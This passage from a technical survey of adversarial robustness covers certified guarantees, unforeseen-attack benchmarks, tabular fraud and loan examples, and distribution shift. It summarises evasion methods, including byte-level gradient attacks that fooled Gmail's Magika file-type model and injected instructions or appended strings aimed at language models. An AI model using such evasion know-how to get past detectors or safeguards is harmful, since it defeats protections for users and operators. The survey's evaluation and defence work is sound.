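| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had nearly the same ordinary accuracy (standard deviation 0.057 points), so an operator could not have used it to predict these differences.

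The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share on MNIST falls by about 59 points, or roughly 30 points for each 0.001. A difference of 0.001 in the networks' typical radii, a seventh of the budget, would therefore produce about the standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of the spread may also reflect how quickly the verifier finished its proofs.

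Le and Cao compare the spread with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and Le and Cao call the papers' results unconvincing. But the ten networks had ordinary training, while the published gains come from methods designed for certification, so the study doesn't show how much those methods vary between seeds. The MNIST budgets were also less than a thirtieth of the 0.3 at which networks trained with interval bounds reach 94% certified accuracy. The study's advice to report the variation is still sound, and De Palma's averages over six training runs are a step toward doing so.

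Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves to see whether the networks that earned the best certificates on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between halves was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce networks that were easier to certify. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.31, perhaps because those networks differed less and chance had more effect with only 50 images in each half. Le and Cao consider it unsound to choose a seed by its test result. An operator who still keeps the seed with the best certificates should confirm the result on new inputs and certify the network again after each retraining.

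### What a usable certificate must state

A supervisor can use a certificate as evidence only if it identifies exactly what the proof covers. A certificate for the payment filter might contain the following entries, which are invented for illustration.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Filter 4.2, with its input scaling, threshold and file checksum | The proof may not hold for a retrained or adjusted model |
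| Arithmetic | 32-bit, with named software and hardware, one payment at a time | Rounding can change a borderline answer |
| Norm | L2, on the scaled amount and account age | The same payment has a different radius in each norm |
| Radius | 0.25, with examples in money and days | A bare number does not show which changes are covered |
| Failure probability | 0.001 per certificate for smoothing | Some certificates may be false |
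| Test population | 2,000 payments from March, half of them fraudulent, none used in training or tuning | The certified share may differ for other payments |

The more certificates an operator issues, the greater the chance that at least one is false. If each has a failure probability of 0.001, up to about ten in 10,000 could be false on average. To keep the chance of even one false certificate among the 10,000 below 0.001, the operator could allow each a failure probability of only 0.0000001. With σ = 0.5 and a model that gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an input the same label, this stricter limit lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.8.

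The size of the test sample limits how precisely the certified share can be estimated. If 54% of 100 randomly chosen inputs are certified, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 3 points. Fraudulent payments need a large enough sample of their own, because if 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten fraudulent ones.

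## Which attacks do the standard tests leave out?

Small norm budgets became the standard largely because they are convenient. A program can check that an altered image is within 8/255 of the original without anyone looking at it, and laboratories that use the same budget can compare their results. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes how resistance to these small changes became the field's usual meaning of "robust", and adds that it remains unclear how this definition applies to vision models in real use or to other kinds of data.

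A budget of 8/255 excludes many changes that people barely notice. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, black and white swap at every pixel. That is the largest possible L-infinity change, but the picture still shows the same stripes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees has a similar effect along every edge. A sticker on a road sign covers only a small patch but can change the pixels there completely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier attacks of these kinds, including some that search for a harmful rotation, some that use patterned spectacle frames to mislead face recognition, and some that use an image generator to edit the picture's content.

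### Attacks that the defender did not train against

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders may not use in training. In a later version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded it to eight main attacks. Each applies one kind of distortion to the image and uses projected gradient descent to find a harmful version of it. For example, the snow attack adjusts the brightness of individual flakes, and the elastic attack warps the picture. The researchers also had people check that the distortions did not change what the images show.

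The benchmark's score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack.

| Network and training | No attack | L-infinity, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, against L-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
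| ResNet-50, against L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, against L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training against a norm carries over only partly to other attacks. The ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity changes keeps 38.9% accuracy under L-infinity attack and 10.0% under the others. DINOv2, a much larger network, does better on the unforeseen attacks without adversarial training. A leaderboard based on L-infinity would therefore rank these models in the wrong order for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

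The average also overstates the robustness of every model in the table, because attackers do not pick methods at random. An attacker who could choose among the eight would leave the ConvNeXt network with at most 2.5% accuracy.

Training harder against one norm can make a model weaker against other attacks. The original version of the benchmark scores a model relative to networks trained against the attack being tested, which would score about 100. When Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity training budget from 8 to 16 brightness levels, the L-infinity score rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the score for unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5. Training against L2 changes gave a better score for unforeseen attacks, 50.7. A method called AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations into the training images, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy.

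### Training against several norms at once

One remedy is to train against more than one kind of change. Researchers usually combine L-infinity and L2 with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an L1 budget of 12 can change 12 values from 0 to 1, while an attacker with the L-infinity budget of 8/255 can't change even one value that much.

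*RAMP* (2024) measures success by union accuracy, which counts an image only if the model withstands all three kinds of attack. *S2O* (2026) points out that this figure cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single norm. It can be much lower. If a model withstands L-infinity attacks on 60 of 100 images and L1 attacks on 50, it could withstand both on as few as 10 or as many as 50.

One way to train for union accuracy is to attack each image in every norm and learn from the most harmful result. According to *RAMP*, this gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, because the training images become so unlike ordinary ones. Averaging the losses from the different attacks preserves more clean accuracy but protects less well against the worst of them. Both take more computation because every image needs several attacks.

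Multi-norm training also works for certified robustness. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports higher certified union accuracy than other multi-norm methods in most of its comparisons, by 20% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. Its networks also had better certified robustness to geometric changes than networks trained on a single norm.

Training against several norms together can add very little robustness to attacks outside those norms. When Kang and colleagues trained against both L-infinity and L2, the best score for unforeseen attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, although the training took twice as much computation as L2 training alone.

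### A loan application that cannot exist

Credit, fraud and medical systems often use tabular data, where norm budgets fit even less well. A feature may be a category or a whole number, and rules may link several features.

Suppose a lender's model uses three numbers: income, debt and the debt ratio, which is debt divided by income. Income and debt are in units of 100,000. The model refuses a loan when

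debt + ratio − income > 0.25.

An applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 has an income of 0.40, a debt of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.50. The score is 0.30, so the model refuses the loan.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.02, a standard attack would raise income to 0.42 and lower debt to 0.18 and the ratio to 0.48. The score falls to 0.24 and the model approves. But 0.18 divided by 0.42 is 0.43, so no applicant could have these three values, and a lender who calculates the ratio from debt and income would never see them. Within the budget, no change that keeps the ratio equal to debt divided by income brings the score below 0.26, so the refusal is stable.

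Now suppose the applicant secretly borrows 2,000 from a relative to pay off part of the recorded debt for a few weeks. The debt falls to 0.18, income stays at 0.40, and the ratio becomes 0.45. The score is 0.23, so the model approves the loan. This change obeys the rule and is easy to arrange, but the ratio has moved by 0.05, which is outside the budget. The norm-based test has therefore found an impossible attack and missed a possible one. (If the applicant had repaid the 2,000 from savings, the same numbers would show a real improvement.)

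As in the payment example, the norm also doesn't account for what each change costs. Forging a payslip may cost far more, and carry more risk, than hiding a small debt. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) proposed a threat model for tabular data based on the attacker's costs and gains. In the loan example, if the loan is worth 1,500 to the applicant, hiding the debt at a cost of 100 is worthwhile, but forging a payslip at a cost of 2,000 is not, however small the change in the data. However, someone has to estimate these costs, and a supervisor would have to agree that they are realistic.

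### How tabular models perform under valid attacks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 models on five tasks: credit scoring, botnet detection, phishing, malware detection and survival in intensive care. It specifies rules for each data set. In the phishing data, for instance, a web address cannot be shorter than the host name inside it. In the botnet data, an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections. In the credit data, which come from a lending company, the attacker may not alter the features that the company controls.

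The attack combines a gradient method that penalises broken rules with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate inputs and keeps the best ones. It starts only from inputs that an attacker would want misclassified, such as loan requests that the lender should refuse. An altered input that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. The researchers kept using the L2 norm to limit the size of the change because nobody had compared the alternatives, including the one Kireev and colleagues proposed, or tested them against human judgement.

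These are the credit-scoring results for five kinds of network:

| Network | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
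| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five networks' accuracies are within about three points of one another without an attack, but range from zero to 53.6% under attack. A lender that chose a model by its ordinary accuracy could easily pick one that fails completely under attack. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust without reducing their ordinary accuracy. It failed on STG and TabNet, leaving those models useless even without an attack.

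Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. For ordinarily trained models, robustness to these attacks was unrelated to robustness to valid ones, so a supervisor could not use a standard norm-based attack even to rank such models.

The malware models have at least 92% accuracy under attack in every case, but this may be due more to a weak attack than to robust models. Each malware sample has 24,222 features, and most of them take part in every rule, so valid changes are hard to find. The benchmark covers only defences based on adversarial training and added data, since published defences of other kinds have repeatedly failed once testers adapted their attacks to them. It also leaves out tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables, so it doesn't measure their robustness.

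### Network traffic and two different denominators

An attacker on a network controls only part of the record that a monitoring system receives. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) groups a connection's features by who determines them. The sender directly sets the destination port and the sizes of outgoing packets. Flow rates depend on how the sender behaves over time, and the remote machine determines how much data comes back. In a data set from 2018, the sender directly controls 14 of 25 features.

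Li's systems turn these features into text, and a language model with 8 billion parameters classifies the type of traffic from that text. Li certifies the answers with randomized smoothing but adds noise only to the features that the sender directly controls, so the certificate covers only changes to those features.

This worked only after Li fine-tuned the language models on noisy copies of the data, which raised one model's certified accuracy on the 2018 data from 20.6% to 76% at an L2 radius of 0.05. The same fine-tuned model reached only 4% with noise on every feature, but it had never trained on that kind of noise. A model trained on it reached 57%. On a second data set, training and certifying with noise on every feature gave 99%, compared with 82% for the traffic-aware method. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the same noise in training and certification, as Li acknowledges.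 Choosing the right features affects the meaning of the certificate more than the score.

The study also compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. For another model on the 2018 data, certified accuracy is 67.5% and accuracy under an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 is 91.4%. The 24-point difference overstates the gap because the percentages have different denominators. The 67.5% is a share of all connections, whereas the 91.4% is a share of only those the model classified correctly before the attack. The smoothed model classifies about 79% of connections correctly without an attack, so it gets roughly 72% of all connections right under attack.

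The norms also differ. An attacker who changes all 14 features by 0.05 moves the input an L2 distance of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187, which is beyond the certified radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.187, certified accuracy is 55.0%. The fairest comparison is therefore between about 72% accuracy under attack and 55% certified accuracy. The attack was also fairly weak, because Li designed it on a different model.

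The certificate has a problem similar to the one in the loan example. If an attacker sends larger packets at the same pace, the flow rate also rises. A certificate that holds the flow rate fixed does not cover the resulting record, even though the attacker directly changed only the packet size.

### An attack on the step before the malware scanner

In each of these tests, the attacker tries to fool the model that makes the final decision, but a deployed system may have an easier target. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, which checks attachments in several steps. A quick scan looks for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file type, and the system sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a document for something else, the file may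 go to a scanner that is not equipped to find the malware in it.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version at the time, so the researchers could calculate gradients on the exact model in use. They limited the number of bytes they changed and kept each file valid. Changing 13 bytes, just under 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads from each file, fooled it in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also got one malicious file through the whole system to their own account. That case proves that evasion was possible, but the 90% applies only to Magika, and Gmail's other checks would have stopped many of the files.

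As a defence, the researchers first tried retraining the model and keeping the new version private. This helped, but an attacker could train many similar models and find changes that worked against all of them. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90% at the largest budget they tried. They settled on scrambling the input with a secret key before it reaches the model, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models succeeded in only 20% of cases, even when changing 50 bytes. Google has since put the defence into Gmail.

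The fall from 90% to 20% overstates what the scrambling achieves, because the attacker had the model's weights in the first test but not in the second. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access, or with enough attempts against the live system, could still succeed. They aimed only to make Magika robust enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

The number of changed bytes is a crude measure here, since a malware writer doesn't need to keep the edit small. It is used because it gives a rough idea of difficulty and lets researchers compare defences.

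### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) summed up a common criticism of this research in the phrase "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify any attacker who had used gradients against a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the same point about intrusion detection. Outsiders normally cannot see an intrusion detection model's gradients, and these systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. By this account, the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

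Collections of supposedly real attacks offer some support for this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases drawn mainly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a realistic or even live system, but it was unclear who would do so with bad intent.

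This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a successful evasion raises no alarm and the operator may never learn of it. Even an investigator who finds the altered file may not be able to tell whether the attacker used gradients or trial and error.

Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases. They note the usual explanation, that attackers have easier methods, such as making random changes until one works, but they argue that this depends on the system. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work, but Google's publication of Magika made a gradient attack on the file-type step comparatively easy. They expect similar weak points in other systems as more of them add machine-learning components.

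The standard tests have a bigger problem with which changes they allow than with how the attacker searches for a harmful one. If a model withstands every change within a realistic limit, the search method does not matter. But if the limit is unrealistic, a fraudster can get past the model with a simple change that the test left out. A payment firm would probably learn more from testing its model against the tricks in its own fraud records, and easy variations on them, than from a more precise score under a norm-based limit.

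### Language models and free text

Researchers have not agreed on which changes to allow when testing a language model that reads free text. A claims system might read "The customer did not receive the goods". Deleting "not" changes only one word but reverses the meaning, so the right answer changes too. Rewriting the sentence as "The parcel never arrived" changes almost every word but leaves the claim the same. An attacker could also add an instruction to mark the claim as urgent. The facts of the claim would not change, and a person would probably ignore the instruction, but no limit on the number of edited words would distinguish it from an honest extra detail.

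Nasr and colleagues mention published attacks that add or remove spaces and letters, others that insert unrelated sentences, and a later one that appends a string of text to the user's request. A model that resists one of these may still fail against another, and percentages from different tests have no clear relation to each other. Many language models also write open-ended answers, so testers must first agree on what counts as an error.

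A narrower task makes the problem manageable. Li could certify a language model because the attacker changes numbers within known limits, and a fixed template then turns those numbers into text. The medical-chatbot proofs in the verification contest cover only a box around known rewordings, so a rewording outside it could still change the answer. An operator whose system accepts letters, emails or uploaded documents has no such limits, and would have to specify which changes should leave the decision the same before anyone could test a claim of robustness.

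## Does robustness survive a change in the data?

Most robustness scores come from test data that resemble the training data. A deployed system soon receives data that differ from the training data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a payment firm enters another country, or customers change how they shop. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

When the data shifts, an operator needs to know whether a robust model still classifies unaltered inputs correctly, whether it still resists attacks, and whether a proof can cover the shift itself. Accuracy usually falls, and resistance to attacks falls further. The available proofs cover only shifts whose size is already known.

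### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Researchers can create shifted images by using a program to add common corruptions such as noise, blur or fog to ordinary test images, as in the ImageNet-C collection. They can also gather new photographs of the same classes, which gives a natural shift. For the ObjectNet collection, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

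*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested robust CIFAR-10 models on 15 kinds of corruption and four natural shifts. The table compares three adversarially trained networks with CARD-Deck, a method that led RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions. The attacks use an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, shifted images | Under attack, familiar images | Under attack, shifted images |
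|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Top-ranked robust network, 2023 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Small robust network, 2020 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

CARD-Deck loses 13 points of accuracy on shifted images, while the adversarially trained networks lose 17 to 19. But CARD-Deck has almost no resistance to attack, whether or not the images are shifted. An operator who has tested a model on foggy photographs therefore cannot tell from that test how well it resists attack.

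Averages over many shifts also hide how a model fails as conditions get worse. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to apply 14 changes of weather and style at five levels of severity. The accuracy ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the type and the severity of the change. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's lead over another can disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger. If a transport firm tests its cameras in light snow, the model that performs best may not be the best one in a blizzard.

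### Robust training and misleading backgrounds

Models often rely on spurious features, which go together with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. For example, water birds usually appear in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can increase this reliance and so make a shift in those features more harmful.

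A model with two inputs shows why. Let the bird's shape be +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let the background be +1 for water and −1 for land. The model outputs "water bird" when a weighted sum of the two is above zero. If shape has a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0, a water bird in front of water scores 1 and has an L2 radius of 1. If each input has a weight of 0.5, the score is still 1 but the radius rises to 1/√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.41, because the attacker must spread the perturbation over both inputs. Training against L2 attacks therefore favours using the background. But when a water bird stands on land, the equally weighted model gives a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and cannot classify the bird.

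An L-infinity attacker can change both inputs by the full budget at once, so the radius stays at 1 even when the weight is spread across them. If the background has a larger scale, with values of +3 and −3, equal weights raise the radius to 2, but the model misclassifies a water bird on land, which scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ImageNet networks, ten trained against L2 attacks and ten against L-infinity attacks. They replaced the background of each photograph with one from the same class or from a random class and compared the accuracies. Nine of the L2-trained networks and five of the L-infinity-trained ones lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

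In a second test, they retrained each network's last layer on bird photographs, 95% of which had the usual background. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L-infinity-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds.

This explains why robust networks do worse on some shifts than on others. ImageNet-C's corruptions damage both the object and the background, and the robust networks' accuracy on it fell roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy. Their accuracy fell further on ObjectNet, which lacks familiar backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues also cite medical models that detected pneumonia and COVID-19 partly from marks specific to one hospital and then did poorly at others. Those studies show why a hospital should test a robust scan classifier on its own scans before relying on it, although they did not concern adversarial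 training.

A spurious feature can even improve a robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a faint red tint and most of those in the other five a faint green one. Networks trained on these images were more accurate under attack than networks trained on images whose tint was unrelated to their class, as long as the test images kept the same pattern. A supervisor who tests a model only on data from the operator's usual source could therefore mistake reliance on a cue that will later disappear for robustness.

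In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied when the harm occurs. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They measured the second classifier's accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. L2 perturbations generally reduced this accuracy or left it unchanged. L-infinity perturbations could raise it when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, L-infinity perturbations raised accuracy if the real feature was easier to learn than the spurious one and tended to lower it if the real feature was harder to learn.

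These results fit the mixed behaviour of the L-infinity-trained image networks, but they come from linear models and artificial data, and the theoretical calculations use a budget of only 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how easily a model can learn each feature in real data, so an operator cannot yet use their conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help.

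### Resistance to attack on shifted images

In the earlier table, the top-ranked robust network keeps 82% of its accuracy on shifted images but only 63% of its accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues found similar losses across 706 models, 187 published by others and the rest trained for the study. They ran about 60,700 evaluations over 23 data shifts and six shifts in attack type. To make this feasible, they used an attack that gives similar results to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster.

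When only the images changed, average accuracy under attack fell by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet, both with L-infinity budgets. The drop on CIFAR-10 was much larger for some shifts, at 30 points for fog, 32 for altered contrast, and 38 for a set of artistic renditions.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Attacks within the usual perturbation budget make some clear CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable to people, and they probably do so more often when the images show thick fog. Measuring how well people classify the attacked, shifted images would show how much of the loss a better model could recover.

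For most shifts, accuracy under attack on unshifted images linearly predicts accuracy under attack on shifted ones, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. RobustBench's maintainers had earlier found a similar linear relationship, but Li and colleagues point out that it was based on only 39 models and three shifts. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy does not predict accuracy under attack after a shift.

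The line fits less well for noise, fog and contrast, and the models that depart from it tend to be among the best. The clearest case is a training method called HAT, whose accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with nine points for the average model. HAT ranked 22nd on familiar images but 57th once Li and colleagues took the shifts into account. An operator can use the line to shortlist models, but should test the chosen one directly.

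### Where the line leads

Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on familiar images. Under attack on shifted images, that model would be 66% accurate on CIFAR-10 and only 43% accurate on ImageNet. For ImageNet photographs in fog, accuracy under attack rises by only about one point for every ten points gained on familiar images.

Extrapolating from the two networks at the ends of the earlier table gives nearly the same result for CIFAR-10. From the small 2020 network to the top-ranked one, accuracy under attack rises by 27.4 points on familiar images and 19.1 on shifted ones, or about 0.7 points on shifted images for each point on familiar ones. At that rate, a network that reached 100% on familiar images would reach about 65% on shifted ones. At about 90% on familiar images, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy would plateau,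 it would reach about 58% on shifted ones.

Li and colleagues also observe that more robust models lose more robustness when the data shifts, which they describe as diminishing returns. The top-ranked network loses 26 points and the small one loses 18. But the top-ranked network keeps 63% of its original robustness and the small one keeps 58%, so the network with the better score on familiar images loses a smaller share of its robustness.

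The ceiling is based on the assumption that future methods will follow the same line as past ones. Extra training data, larger models and better designs all raised accuracy on attacked, shifted images, but mostly by moving models along the line. A training method called VR beat the line's prediction by only 1.7 points. Combining adversarial training with a method designed for shifts lowered accuracy on attacked, shifted images to 26.2%, from 30.2% with adversarial training alone. A few methods beat the line by 9 to 16 points, but only when the type of attack changed.

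### Training for a neighbourhood of distributions

An operator would prefer a model whose training already allowed for a shift. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the original one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement of examples needed to turn one distribution into another. The paper usually measures each example's movement as the square of the distance it travels. Moving every payment by 0.2 then gives an average of 0.04, and so does moving a quarter of the payments by 0.4 and leaving the rest alone.

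Let z₀ be an example from the original distribution P₀, z a changed version of it, and c(z, z₀) the cost of the change. The training objective is

minimise over θ: max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P [ L(θ, z) ].

Here L is the loss, W is the Wasserstein distance, and ρ is the largest distance allowed, so the permitted distributions form a ball around P₀. Nobody can search through all of them, but a duality theorem turns the inner maximum into a calculation on one example at a time:

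min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀ [ φ(z₀) ] }, where φ(z₀) = max over z of { L(θ, z) − γ · c(z, z₀) }.

For each example, the attacker looks for the change that maximizes the loss minus a penalty, which is γ times the distance moved.

Suppose the loss rises by 2 for every unit that an example moves in the harmful direction. A move of length m then raises the loss by 2m and incurs a penalty of γm². The net gain is largest at m = 1/γ, where it also equals 1/γ. With ρ = 0.04, the total increase in the loss is 0.04γ + 1/γ, which is smallest at γ = 5, where it equals 0.4. Moving every example by 0.2 gives the same answer directly, because it uses the full allowance of 0.2² = 0.04 and raises the loss by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

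Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this objective. If the cost is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer moves, the ball contains only distributions in which no example has moved further than ε, and the objective becomes the one that Mądry and colleagues used. With the squared cost, a ball of size ρ contains every attack that moves each example by up to √ρ, as well as attacks that move a few examples much further.

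In practice, Sinha and colleagues choose a penalty γ and train the model on the changed examples that maximise φ. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the quantity in the braces has only one peak, so a gradient search reliably finds the worst change, which projected gradient descent does not guarantee. But a high penalty allows only small shifts. ReLU networks are also not smooth enough, so Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function. On handwritten digits, their method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against small attacks but did worse against large ones.

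The theory also gives a certificate. With high probability, the average loss on any distribution within ρ is at most

γρ + (average of φ over the training examples) + an error term.

The error term shrinks as the number of examples grows. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted their certificates.

### A guarantee on accuracy after a shift

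A supervisor would find a guarantee on accuracy easier to interpret than one on average loss. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, provide one by adapting randomized smoothing. Their model adds random noise to each input once and classifies the result. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ erf( ε / (2√2 · σ) ).

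Here ε is the Wasserstein distance, this time with the plain distance as the transport cost, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1.

As in ordinary smoothing, moving an input moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The model gives the same outputs on the overlap, so its chance of being right can change by at most the share that does not overlap. That share grows more slowly as the distance increases, so the average change over all inputs cannot exceed the value of the formula at the average distance, ε.

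Suppose a model is 85% accurate with σ = 0.5. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy is 77% after a shift of 0.1 and 47% after a shift of 0.5. The shift measures only the average distance that inputs move, so an attacker can leave most inputs alone and move the vulnerable ones a long way.

For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure distance not in pixel values but by how strongly a change multiplies the red, green and blue in an image. A visible change of tint can therefore count as a short distance. One version of their model uses a single, randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled so that colour shifts don't change it. Its guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% under colour shifts of any size.

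The formula needs a value for ε, which an operator cannot easily supply because it depends on how the data will shift in the future, and the operator has only past data. Even a past shift is hard to measure. Two batches of photographs from the same camera contain no identical pictures, so they seem some distance apart even when nothing has changed. Real shifts also rarely consist of a single transformation. If a new scanner alters both colour and sharpness, no colour shift turns the old images into the new ones, so the colour distance is infinite and the formula gives no useful guarantee.

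Kumar and colleagues also assume that a shift changes inputs but never labels. They define the distance between examples with different labels as infinite. If the share of fraudulent payments rises from 1% to 2%, the distance between the old and new data is therefore infinite, even if each kind of payment looks exactly as before. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a customer cannot use it to find out whether the filter was right to freeze a particular account.

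Pointwise certificates avoid some of these problems. A verifier can prove that the answer for a new input is stable whatever distribution the input came from, so an operator who computes a certificate for every decision doesn't need to know how large the shift is. A shift can still change how many inputs get a certificate and how many certified answers are correct.

### Drift and attack together

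In fraud and malware detection, ordinary data and attackers' methods both change over time. A malware scanner such as Gmail's has to handle both changes at once. An invented example, which follows the payment filter over one year, shows how gradual change, or drift, can help an attacker.

In January, a typical fraudulent payment has an amount a of 1 and an account age b of 0.6, so its score, 2a − b − 0.5, is 0.9. Nobody has yet tried to fool the filter, but during the year a popular payment app lowers its transfer limit, and by December the typical fraudulent payment has an amount of 0.8, with the account age still at 0.6.

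| Typical fraudulent payment | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Does the filter flag it? | Yes | Yes |
| L-infinity radius | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Score after an attack of size 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

If the firm receives 1,000 such payments in each month, the filter's detection rate is 100% in both. But an attack of size 0.2 that would have failed every time in January succeeds every time in December. The firm's January robustness test is out of date, and the firm can't tell this from the filter's ordinary accuracy. The effect would be less extreme in real models, as it was in the image networks, which lost a larger share of their resistance than of their accuracy.

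### What monitoring can detect

The payment firm could have noticed the change by calculating the radius of newly confirmed fraudulent payments each month. The typical radius would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.17 before anyone exploited it. For a deep network, the firm could repeat a fixed attack on recent inputs or track the share of those inputs that a verifier can certify.

These checks need correct labels, which may arrive months later. Li and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need labels. They attacked familiar and shifted images and counted how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer. Agreement on familiar images linearly predicted agreement on shifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for a newly collected set of photographs and 0.95 for one kind of noise. Earlier work used the same pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy without labels, so an operator could perhaps use it to estimate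 resistance to attack.

The evidence covers only two shifts on CIFAR-10, and the method needs several robust models instead of one. The method would probably also miss a model like HAT, whose resistance falls far below the general trend.

Comparing the overall pattern of inputs from month to month is simpler, and it can reveal a new scanner or an influx of new customers. It is much less useful against an attacker. If fraudsters alter one payment in 1,000 by 0.3, the average payment changes by only 0.0003. If they start making payments that look just like those of honest customers, the filter's accuracy can fall while the inputs as a whole look almost the same. A large change may also be harmless, such as the rise in spending before a holiday.

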